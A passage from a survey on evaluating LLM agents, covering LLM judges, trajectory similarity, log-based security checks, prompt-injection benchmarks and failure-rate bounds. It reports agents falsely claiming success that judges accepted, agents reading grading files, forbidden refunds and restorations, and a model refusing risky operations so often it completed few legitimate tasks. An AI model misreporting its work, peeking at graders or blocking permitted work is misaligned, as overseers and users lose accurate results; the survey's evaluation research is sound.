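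In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a write it should have withheld, like the airline cancellation. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy, and the two-fact check caught all 11. The check's perfect score follows from how Im selected these runs. Im counted a run as a forbidden write if the annotators rejected the decision to write and the task had not called for one, and the check fails every run that makes a write the task had not called for.

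A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which the annotators rejected the agent's decision on whether to write. The two-fact check caught 24 of these, the judge 8 and the benchmark's scoring 40. Most of the check's misses were runs where a write was due but the agent got its content or timing wrong. At the refund desk, the check would pass a refund of €800 that should have been €80.

The check also has an unfair advantage over the judge, because it uses one fact from the benchmark's answer key and the judge uses none. Im suggests that a business could supply this fact by specifying which types of request should lead to a write. This is easy for a question about opening hours. But whether a cancellation request should lead to a write depends on the policy and the booking details, so a business that could always answer that correctly would already have solved most of the problem.

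On policy compliance, no evaluator beat simply calling every run compliant, and the differences between evaluators were not statistically significant. The labels may be part of the reason, because the annotators agreed poorly on compliance even after settling on a common criterion (a kappa of 0.306). Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that is less distorted when one answer dominates, was 0.595. One annotator was Im and the other a colleague, so two strangers might have agreed even less. *CompliBench* (2026) avoids this problem by planting violations in synthetic conversations, which makes the labels exact, but it still reports only modest accuracy for leading models. They penalised compliant turns too often and missed real violations, mainly because they misjudged which situations a guideline covers.

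Im also gave the full transcripts of the 120 labelled runs to two stronger models:

| Judge | Policy provided? | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) | Agreement on task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | yes | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
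| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| *two-fact check* | | *0* | *2* | *76.6%* |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, was clearly better without the policy. With the policy, it caught every forbidden write but marked as failures 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct.

Sol may not have been wrong about all 40. The annotators called a run compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. A judge that applies the policy literally would fail such runs. It would also fail any run in which the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which breaks the rule behind most of the violations AgentPex reported. Sol and the annotators could therefore be applying different standards to the same policy, and telling Sol which breaches matter might remove many of these failures.

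### Web agents and misleading claims

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the largest human-labelled test of trajectory judges covered here. It contains 1,302 web-agent runs by four models on five benchmarks. Six experts labelled the runs for success, side effects and pointless repetition. On a subset of runs with a second annotator, the two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

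None of the 12 LLM judges reached a precision of 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. The best was GPT-4o at 69.8%. The benchmarks' own rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs, compared with 83.1% for GPT-4o. For example, in one WebArena task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that gives the name in a full sentence.

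The rules therefore understated success and the judge mostly overstated it, as the success rates on WebArena show:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Benchmark's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both methods rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts scored Qwen nine points lower. The judge overstated Qwen's success rate by 19 points and the other agents' by 5 to 9, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct the ranking.

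Side effects were much harder to judge. A judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged 71% of the runs with side effects, but only 7% of the runs it flagged had them. A security assessor using this judge would have to read about 14 flagged runs to find one with a side effect.

Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's account of its own actions. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge described it as purchased.

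Advani tested this weakness by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to distinguish successful runs from failed runs that ended with a claim of success. On τ²-bench, the highest AUROC for any combination of judge and prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. With the message included, the same judge scored 0.576. Giving it the full task specification instead of removing the message raised this to 0.632.

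The agent's closing message also affected how judges rated failed runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges gave runs that admitted failure a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that claimed success. This suggests that the judges relied heavily on the agent's account of its work. If so, training an agent to satisfy such a judge could teach it to sound confident.

Advani reports that judges also did badly on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but that result is much weaker evidence. The AppWorld test set contained only failed runs. The agent claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. The judge had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and get an AUROC of 0.5.

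Simple classifiers that count words and short phrases did better than the judges. After training on labelled τ²-bench runs, they had an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. However, they need those labels, and their AUROC fell to 0.66–0.70 when Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse.

Advani also claims that, for the same amount of human review, such a classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. This comparison seems unfair. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At the 45% rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. The judge found 13%, while the classifier found 72% in its easier test. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so this problem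 doesn't affect the classifier's lead on that measure.

LLM judges of ordinary text have known biases, such as preferring whichever answer comes first or is longer. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes tests for similar biases in judges that compare two trajectories. A judge with trajectory-length bias prefers the longer run even if the extra steps are useless, one with argument blindness misses wrong values in a tool call, and one with hallucination blindness misses a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Each test damages a correct run, for example by repeating steps or changing an amount, and checks whether the judge prefers the original. KC has published results only for text answers, from a single model with 7 billion parameters, so it isn't yet known how common these biases are among trajectory judges.

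### Reference runs and access to the environment

A judge might do better with a reference run to compare against. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,808 synthetic business tasks. A program scored each agent's tool calls against the reference on tool choice, argument names, order and coverage of the request. Six judges rated the same four things, with or without the reference. Without it, all six came within 77–82% of the program's scores on the most vaguely worded requests, regardless of model size.

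Seeing the reference slightly reduced agreement with the program for two of the strongest judges, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suggest that these models relied too much on the reference. But the program's scores also come from comparing trajectories, so a judge can also lose agreement by assessing a run correctly. The program scores order by comparing a run with the reference position by position. At the refund desk, run B matches the reference in none of its six positions and would score 0, while run A, which skips the eligibility check, would score 0.5. A judge that accepted run B's harmless detour would disagree with the program and appear less reliable.

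Human annotators agreed with the program on 92.7% of the scores in a sample of hard tasks, so their disagreement can't explain most of the gap. It may still affect the ranking of the judges. QwQ-32B agreed most with the program when it had the reference, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed most with people.

Letting the judge look things up helps more. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, replayed agents' actions to recreate the final files, databases and documents, and gave judges tools to inspect them. For search tasks, the judges could look up the agent's claims on the web. The benchmark has 516 labelled runs and measures judges by F1, here calculated from the precision and recall of their "success" verdicts:

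| Judge | Reads the run only | Can also use tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.5 | not tested |

Tools raised F1 by about 13 points for both models tested, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools did better than Gemini 3 Pro without them. The absolute scores are less impressive. A judge that passes every run gets an F1 of 67 if half the runs are successes, and Shi and colleagues selected runs in roughly that proportion for most of the tasks. A judge that scores below 67 isn't necessarily useless, because F1 gives no credit for correctly failing a run and so penalises strict judges. But these scores alone don't show that GPT-5.1 or even Claude Opus 4.5 could tell good runs from bad.

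At the refund desk, a judge with access to the payment records would detect that run D never paid the customer, whatever the agent wrote. This would in effect be an outcome check without an answer key. The judge would still need the steps and the policy to fail run A, because that run's payment records are correct. A live service would also have to give the judge access soon after each run, before later transactions change the records.

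### Testing a judge before using it

Judges can agree closely with people when the question is narrow enough. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of personalised phone agents, breaks each task into explicit criteria and has a judge decide whether the agent met each one. On 100 runs, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. This is far better than any of Im's results, although only one person labelled each run, so there is no rate of agreement between people to compare it with. Gemini 3.7 Flash, used as a replacement judge, gave the same verdict on 95.9% of the criteria. A criterion such as "the agent asked for the delivery address" leaves much less to interpret than "the agent handled the customer correctly".

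High raw agreement can also be mostly due to chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) used a judge based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro to decide, for each of 1,917 runs, whether the tool results supported every claim in the agent's answer. The judge agreed with a rule check on 77.6% of runs. However, the judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the rule check 20.9%, and two independent raters with those acceptance rates would agree on about 75.4% of runs by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only 0.09.

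An evaluator can set a minimum standard before choosing a judge. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested LLM judges on detecting lies in conversations between agents. Two people labelled 60 conversations without seeing any judge's verdict. They labelled half of these, the held-out set, only after the grading prompt was final. A judge qualified if its kappa was at least 0.70 on both halves and people rejected no more than 15% of its "lie" verdicts. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 qualified, and GPT-5.1 had an overall kappa of 0.815.

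The 15% limit holds only for conversations with a similar share of lies. On Mohammadi's test set, where three quarters of the runs were faulty, 15.2% of the reply-only judge's alarms were false, just above that limit. If only 5% of runs were faulty, about 91% of its alarms would be false.

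## Whether resemblance to a secure run can verify security

Evaluators can test scores and judges on known faults, but a security assessor also has to worry about faults that nobody has thought of. A high trajectory score might seem to offer a way to establish, for instance, that no customer at the refund desk can get money for somebody else's order:

1. The reference run was secure.
2. The new run closely resembles the reference run.
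3. So the new run was secure.
4. So the agent is secure.

It is doubtful that the reference run can be called secure, because a single run shows at most that nothing forbidden happened in it. If the customer was honest, that is unsurprising and doesn't indicate how the agent would have treated a dishonest one.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a security tool on similar reasoning. The tool learns from past normal runs which tool calls follow which, and under what conditions. A new run $P$ counts as normal if it fits both the learned structure and the learned conditions:

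$$\text{Normal}(P) = \text{Struc}(P) \wedge \text{Sem}(P)$$

They tested it in two simulated settings, healthcare and corporate procurement, each with 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs. Its F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.96. It also detected attacks by a technology company's red team, staff who test the company's own systems by attacking them.

These are good results for an alarm, and Liu and colleagues treat a flagged run as something to investigate further. They don't support concluding that a run classified as normal is secure. Every abnormal run in the benchmark either breaks the usual order of calls or makes no sense as a sequence, so the benchmark contains no harmful run that fits the normal pattern. Some departures from the normal pattern are not security problems. In one of the paper's examples, the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

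The tool also never discards a learned relation between calls. If one of the past runs was compromised, the tool keeps treating that run's pattern as normal, however many good runs follow.

### One forbidden call among fifty good ones

Suppose an agent makes the same 50 calls as the reference run and one forbidden call, such as a refund to a stranger. The longest common subsequence has 50 calls and the longer run has 51, so the similarity is 50/51, or 0.98. Edit similarity gives the same figure. Another agent that makes the 50 calls and three harmless lookups scores lower, at 50/53, or 0.94.

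A run with $n$ matching calls and one forbidden extra call scores $n/(n+1)$, so the same violation lowers the score less in a longer run. If the pass mark is 0.95, a run with one forbidden call passes if it has at least 19 matching calls. Only a pass mark of 1 would reliably exclude forbidden calls, and that would also fail every run with a harmless extra step.

An evaluator could fail any run that contains a forbidden call, as ToolSandbox does with its minefields. The list of forbidden calls would then determine the security verdict, and the similarity score, which averages over steps instead of applying to each one, would add nothing.

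### What the log leaves out

Even a run that matches the reference perfectly may contain a forbidden action if the log is incomplete. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that the smallest unit in an agent's log is a single action, such as a shell command. When an agent runs a helper script, the log records the command but not the files the script opened or the computers it contacted. The two logs can therefore match even if somebody has changed the script since the reference run.

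AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls made by the agent and every process it starts. System calls are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or connect to a network. In one task, an agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. One action in the agent's log was a piece of code that connected to a bibliographic service 35 times to look up seven titles. This was harmless, but it shows how much activity one log entry can cover.

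Bühler and colleagues tested security with five scenarios in which the agent's instructions included one to run a malicious script. They ran each scenario five times with that instruction and five times without it. The agent, based on the older model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. Fixed rules applied to the system calls detected 14 of those 18 runs and raised no alarm in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour.

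All four misses came from one scenario, where the script changed a setting inside the agent's permitted workspace. The change would have done harm only if the agent had taken a further step, which it never did. No rule covered the change itself. More complete records therefore solve only part of the problem, because somebody still has to know which recorded events to forbid.

AgentSpy also measures how similar an agent's runs are, but only to see how consistently it works. It compares two runs separately on commands, files and network hosts, using each item's share of the total. If one run makes 100 file accesses and another makes the same 100 and also opens a private key, their file similarity is 100/102, or 0.98. In the bibliography task, one of three successful runs had a command similarity of only 0.36 to each of the others, yet the worst thing it did was make a few web searches that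 the task didn't require. Bühler and colleagues sensibly use rules, rather than similarity, to check for prohibited actions.

Outcome labels can miss such behaviour too. In 88 combinations of model and task, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers inspected the system-level reports and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of these combinations, and in six the agent had read the files used to grade it.

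### Identical logs with different facts behind them

Some facts that determine whether a run is secure never appear in its log. Suppose two refund-desk runs have the same log, C L P E R Y, with identical arguments. The customer owns the order in the first run, but in the second is a stranger who knows the owner's details. Only the second run violates the security property, yet a score computed from the logs must be the same for both.

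Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, states this limit as a proposition. Let $q(\tau)$ be what a checker observes of a run $\tau$, for instance its log, and let $f(\tau)$ be the fact that the checker has to decide, such as whether the refund went to the right person. A rule $h$ that always gets the fact right from the observation,

$$f(\tau) = h(q(\tau)) \quad \text{for every run } \tau,$$

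exists if and only if any two runs with the same observation also have the same value of $f$.

If such a rule $h$ exists, then two runs with the same observation, $q(\tau) = q(\tau')$, have the same value, because $f(\tau) = h(q(\tau)) = h(q(\tau')) = f(\tau')$. Conversely, if runs with the same observation always have the same value of $f$, then $h$ can assign each observation the value its runs share.

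If two possible runs have the same log, but unlogged facts make one secure and the other insecure, any checker that reads only the log must be wrong about one of them. This applies to rule checks and LLM judges as well as similarity scores. It also explains why Mohammadi's reply-only judge could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged.

Huang illustrates the difference with a telecom policy that forbids agents from restoring a phone line whose contract has ended. A log can show whether the agent restored a line after reading a record that listed the contract as ended, but not whether the contract had really ended, because the record may be out of date.

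Better records can help distinguish secure runs from insecure ones. If the shop sent a code to the phone number on the account and logged whether the customer entered it, the owner's run and the stranger's would usually have different logs. The logs could still be identical if the stranger had the owner's phone. The proposition also concerns only whether a correct rule exists. Building a checker that applies such a rule may be hard even when the log contains enough information.

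### Properties that no single run can have

Some security properties can't be verified from a single run, even with a perfect record of it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance can observe. Whether a run is acceptable depends on what low-clearance users would have observed in another run without those commands.

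Suppose the refund desk keeps a private flag on customers it suspects of fraud, and its replies must not reveal the flag. It tells a flagged customer that the refund will take five days, and tells an otherwise identical customer without the flag that it will take two. Each reply could match a reference run word for word, so someone would have to compare the two replies to see the leak.

Clarkson and Schneider make the distinction precise by describing a system as the set $T$ of all its possible runs. An ordinary property is a set $P$ of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if every run is acceptable:

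$$T \subseteq P$$

An evaluator can check this one run at a time. A hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ is a set of acceptable *systems*, each of which is itself a set of runs, and the system satisfies it if

$$T \in \mathbf{H}$$

A limit on average response time is also a hyperproperty if the average is taken over all runs, because a slow run may be acceptable when most others are fast.

Another of their examples shows that resemblance to a secure run cannot verify properties of this kind. A system holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, and on each run it randomly chooses to output 0, 1 or the secret. The policy is that the *possible* outputs must not depend on the secret. The system satisfies this policy because both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. A second system always outputs the secret, so it violates the policy, and anyone who sees the output learns the secret. But every run of the second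 system is also a possible run of the first, so each one exactly matches a run of a compliant system.

(The policy in this example is weak. If the first system chooses among its three options with equal probability, its output equals the secret two times in three, so it already leaks some information. A policy about probabilities would forbid this, but it would also be a hyperproperty.)

An evaluator can still test some hyperproperties by comparing runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a property *k*-safety if every violation can be shown with at most *k* runs. They prove that checking such a property is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on *k* copies of the system running side by side. An evaluator could run the agent on pairs of cases that differ only in the fraud flag. Language models vary their wording at random, so different replies in a single pair would prove little. The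 evaluator would have to run each case many times and compare how often each reply occurs.

A business could also enforce a stricter rule on single runs with a reference monitor, a program that checks each operation and can block it. *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity* (Schneider, 2011) shows that a reference monitor can't exactly enforce a limit on information flow, because it decides from the current run alone. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as never letting the agent read the fraud flag. This would stop the agent from revealing the flag, but would also stop it from passing suspicious cases to a human colleague.

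### Runs that nobody has seen

Even if the log were complete and the property concerned single runs, a secure run would not show that the agent is secure. Schneider holds that a secure system must withstand all possible attacks, including those its defenders don't know about. A reference run and a new run that matches it cover only two cases, and an attacker can choose one that neither covers.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one observed failure is enough to show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, since the failure may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident. That record doesn't prove the password is safe, but it also can't refute the claim that an attacker will eventually guess it.

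A single counterexample, such as the run with one forbidden call among 51, refutes the claim that resembling the reference run is *sufficient* for security. No observation could refute the claim that resemblance is *necessary* for security, because observation cannot establish that an agent that departs from the reference is secure. Herley warns that claims of necessity that cannot be refuted let security requirements pile up, since new evidence can add a requirement but never remove one. A team that treats every departure from a reference run as a security fault risks accumulating requirements in the same way.

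### What a log can settle

Two weaker conclusions do hold. The first is that if a truthful log contains a forbidden event, the agent has broken the rule, whatever else it did well. One run is enough to show this because, as Clarkson and Schneider explain, the "bad thing" in a safety property is something that an observer can detect in finite time and that no later event can undo. A refund to a stranger remains a violation even if the agent recovers the money a minute later. This is a good reason to look for forbidden events directly instead of asking for an overall verdict, which can miss them, as Im's judge did.

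A log can show whether a particular run followed a rule. If the log is complete for the relevant events, and the evaluator checks every entry against the actions permitted in that situation, a clean result means that no recorded event was forbidden. An exact match with a reference run can establish this too, if every step of the reference was permitted and the same permissions apply to the new run. But checking against a list of permitted actions establishes it without rejecting runs that differ harmlessly from the reference.

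Permissions have to depend on the situation. A refund for order 1001 may be right in a conversation with the order's owner and wrong in any other, so an agent that copied the reference run's arguments exactly could issue a refund that isn't permitted. Even if a run breaks no rules, that doesn't show what the same agent would do for the next customer.

### Four methods on 456 telecom runs

Huang tested how much several methods can establish together, using 456 published runs from τ²-bench's telecom domain. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, had attempted each of 114 tasks four times. Huang started with the benchmark's outcome oracle and added three methods:

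| Method | What it checks | Runs flagged | Total flagged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| outcome oracle | whether the run reached the required result | 231 | 231 |
| rule checker | 19 rules from the policy and support manual | 338 | 391 |
| support check | whether the agent's own observations justified certain claims and purchases | 117 | 401 |
| early-warning monitor | whether the run looks like runs that fail | 183 | 407 |

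The extra methods found problems that the oracle had missed. In 30 runs, the agent restored a phone line after reading that its contract had ended, and the oracle passed 22 of them. The support check also flagged a run that broke no rule. The agent checked the customer's usage before selling data, as required, but ignored the result. It read twice that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told them there was plenty left, and then charged them $2 for another gigabyte.

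However, a flagged run isn't necessarily insecure. Many of the rules concern troubleshooting, such as confirming that a SIM card works after the customer has reseated it. Huang left out a twentieth rule, against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, because the agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs.

The monitor's contribution is even weaker. Huang trained it on the oracle's labels and set its threshold to allow false alarms on up to 10% of the runs that the oracle passed. The monitor flagged 22 of those 225 runs, or 9.8%. These 22 include the six runs that only the monitor flagged, so those six may just be false alarms that the threshold allowed.

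The monitor also comes closest to judging runs by resemblance, since it learned what successful and failed runs look like. It detected 161 of the 231 failures but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. When Huang instead trained it on labels for the rule against these restorations, it detected 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

That leaves 49 runs with no flag. Huang stresses that the absence of a flag isn't evidence of compliance, because each method checks only for its own kind of failure. An independent audit might find a problem in some of these runs, or in none.

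Nor can better outcome results stand in for a check of the policy. Let $F$ be the event that the oracle fails a run and $V$ the event that the run violates the policy. Every violation occurs either in a run that the oracle fails or in one that it passes, so

$$\Pr(V) \le \Pr(F) + \Pr(V \text{ and not } F)$$

An evaluator can make $\Pr(F)$ as small as they like without learning anything about the last term. In the extreme case, the oracle could pass every run while every run breaks the policy. For the ended-contract rule, the last term was 22 runs in 456, or 4.8%, and Huang could measure it only because that rule had a separate check.

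One method, a gate on restoration calls, did produce a guarantee for future runs. The gate rejects a restoration if the agent has already read that the contract ended. Huang replayed the runs' restoration calls through it, and it rejected all 30. As long as every restoration call goes through the gate and the gate has the full history, the agent can't make a forbidden restoration in any run, including one that an attacker has designed. The guarantee depends on the recorded contract status, which may differ from the true one. A gate can only reject calls, so it can't make an agent carry out a required check after a repair.

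### When an attack counts as successful

Outcome labels are better than resemblance to a secure run for verifying security, because a label can directly record whether the harm occurred. But an attack label can mean that the experimenters planted an attack, that the agent tried to comply with it, or that protected data left the system.

*EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest of these meanings. In each of its 450 tasks, the user asks for something harmless, but an attacker has placed malicious content somewhere in the agent's workspace. An attack counts as successful only if evidence from the agent's actions, the operating system's records and the final state of the environment confirms the specific harm the attacker intended. It doesn't count if the agent only agrees to the malicious request, or tries to carry it out and fails.

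Kuang and colleagues tested three models, each with three harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and permissions). Attacks succeeded in 1,517 of the 4,050 runs, or 37.46%. They kept a task only if its attack had succeeded in at least two of three trial runs on one fixed configuration, so this rate is not an estimate of how often attacks work in practice.

An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it gets little done. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 4.44% of the time, partly because the model often refused or interrupted risky operations. With two of the three harnesses, it also completed only 27% and 30% of users' legitimate tasks. Schneider notes that a system that does nothing leaks no secrets. With the third harness, Claude Code, Opus 5 completed 73% of the tasks, so security and usefulness don't always conflict. But an attack success rate is hard to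 interpret without the task success rate.

Counting only confirmed harm also has a drawback. If an agent tries to send out protected data and a network fault stops it, no harm occurs and the label is correct. But an assessor who wants to know whether the agent would resist the next attempt should still treat the run as a warning, much like the near misses that Rabinovich and colleagues counted.

How a label is defined can change the totals a great deal. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses 4,047 sessions and counts 1,358 as malicious. In another 1,002 sessions, the malicious version of a tool setup ran but the agent never used the targeted tool. The paper counts these "dormant" sessions as negatives. Counting them as attacks would have raised the number of positives by 74%. The paper also excludes 396 sessions from scoring because they were ambiguous.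 *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, warns that its risk labels describe the harm that would follow if an attack succeeded, and aren't evidence that any stage of the attack took place.

Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found this confusion in their own experiment, which tested four small models with clean tool descriptions and with descriptions containing hostile instructions. Their grading program used the condition as one of its inputs. If an agent made two authorised calls and completed its task, the program could record a benign success in the clean condition and a successful attack in a hostile one. The results had seemed clear because the program recorded successful attacks only in the hostile conditions.

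They regraded the runs using only what the agents had done and what they had been authorised to do. Of 70 runs labelled as successful attacks or hijack attempts, 58 were authorised, harmless completions. Of the other 12, ten were technically invalid, one was an ordinary task failure and one was a real hijack attempt. The program had also labelled four runs as critical exploits, and three of these were confirmed transfers of protected data. All three transfers and the hijack attempt involved the same model.

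The regrading also distinguished cases where a model resisted an attack from cases where it malfunctioned. In 84 of the 180 distinct requests, the model's output didn't meet the technical requirements for grading. One model failed this way on all 45 of its requests, so an evaluator who counted only successful attacks would have given it a perfect security record.

Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple test that would have exposed the original error. Let $B$ be the recorded behaviour and $T$ the experimental condition. A grader $f$ should give the same verdict when only the condition changes:

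$$f(B, T_0) = f(B, T_1)$$

Their software had passed all its earlier tests, but none of those tests had kept the behaviour fixed and changed the condition. A grader that passes such a test could still be invalid because it applies the wrong definition of harm. Two reviewers who didn't know the conditions agreed with each other on all 96 gradable requests and disagreed with the new grading rules on four. One of the four was the hijack attempt, which the reviewers considered a successful attack.

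### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose an assessor has reliable labels, tests an agent 300 times and records no security failure. If the true failure rate is $\pi$ and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-\pi)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives the general formula, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

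$$(1-\pi_u)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

For 300 runs, $\pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/300}$, or 0.99%. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of runs, which gives 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three", and cautions that a drug may have a side effect even if none has been observed.

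The bound holds only if the runs are independent, and agent evaluations often repeat the same tasks. In Huang's telecom runs, the agent never broke the rule against making more than one call per message. Treating all 456 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66%. Huang instead treats the 114 tasks as the independent units, which raises the bound to 2.6%.

The difference can be much larger. Ahmed and Abbas's experiment produced 10,200 rows of results from only 15 distinct scenarios. The models ran without randomness, so repeated requests gave identical outputs. If none of the scenarios had contained a failure, the formula would have given a bound of 0.03% with $n = 10{,}200$ and 18% with $n = 15$. Even the 18% bound would be valid only if the 15 scenarios were a random sample of the situations that matter.

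An adaptive attacker, who looks for weaknesses and changes approach after each attempt, breaks a different assumption. The bound limits the average failure rate over the kinds of request that the assessor tested, in the proportions in which they occurred. If requests of type $x$ make up a share $w_x$ of the tests and fail with probability $p_x$, the average is

$$\pi = \sum_x w_x\, p_x$$

An attacker doesn't draw requests at random from this mixture. They look for the type with the highest $p_x$ and use it every time.

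Suppose one request in 1,000 at the refund desk is of a type that always leads to a wrongful refund. The average failure rate is 0.1%, well below the bound. The probability that 300 random tests contain no such request is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%, so the assessor will probably see nothing wrong. An attacker who finds that type of request will succeed every time. Running 3,000 tests would reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, but there could be other weaknesses that only one in a million ordinary requests would trigger.

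EvoRiskBench contains a real example of a low average hiding a serious weakness. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 60 of 1,350 runs (4.44%). One combination of entry point and type of harm accounts for 17 of those successes, in only 30 runs. With Claude Code, attacks of this kind succeeded in all ten runs.

An attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly, even without a special weakness to exploit. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

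Testing with hostile requests is more informative than testing with ordinary ones, but the results apply only to the attacks tested. Huang therefore records this evidence separately and doesn't count it towards claims about ordinary use without a further argument. The evidence can also go out of date, because attackers change their methods in response to new defences.

To cover attacks that nobody has tried, an assessor needs an argument about how the system works. Herley points out that even a formal proof of security depends on assumptions about what an attacker can't do, and that a successful attack would expose a mistake in those assumptions. At the refund desk, the shop could make `issue_refund` itself reject any order that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer. The assessor would then have to check that code and find out whether an attacker could log in as somebody else or reach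 the payment system another way. How closely the agent's runs resembled a reference would no longer matter for this property.

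## Whether an agent really discovered something

Agents can also help the assessor by looking for weaknesses before an attacker does. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCyBench*, note that Mozilla credited one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with finding 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of Firefox. In 2025 Mozilla had shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month. To call such a finding the agent's discovery is to make three claims:

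- The finding is true.
- The agent reached it by its own search.
- The agent didn't already know it.

Suppose an agent examines the refund desk and reports that `issue_refund` pays out on other customers' orders. The finding is true if the tool does this. The agent reached it by its own search if it worked out the flaw from the code or from how the desk behaved, and not from a hint in its instructions or a web page. The last condition fails if the agent had read about the flaw in its training data.

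The shop's owner may only care whether the finding is true, but someone who wants to know what the agent could find in unfamiliar software needs all three. An agent can also discover a flaw that other people already know about, as long as the agent didn't know about it.

| Evidence | Shows that the finding is true | Shows that the agent found it itself | Shows that it was new to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
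| resemblance to a human solution | no | no | no |
| a trace of where the answer came from | partly | yes | only if the agent reveals that it is recalling |
| a match with a list of known vulnerabilities | yes | no | no |
| a replay of the attack, with checks on its effect | yes | no | no |
| disguised software, or a flaw nobody had reported | no | no | mostly |

### Comparing a run with an expert's solution

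Many tests of this ability use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. An agent passes if it submits the flag. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, considered this pass criterion too coarse and built CTFJudge, an LLM judge that compares the agent's run with an expert's written solution.

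CTFJudge turns the expert's solution into a step-by-step summary $G$ and the agent's run into a summary $T$. It rates the run on several factors and combines the ratings into a CTF Competency Index:

$$\text{CCI}(T,G) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,F_i(T,G), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Here $F_i$ is the rating on factor $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The six factors are vulnerability understanding, reconnaissance thoroughness, exploitation methodology, technical accuracy, efficiency of approach, and adaptability. Shao and colleagues weight them equally, so each $w_i$ is 1/6.

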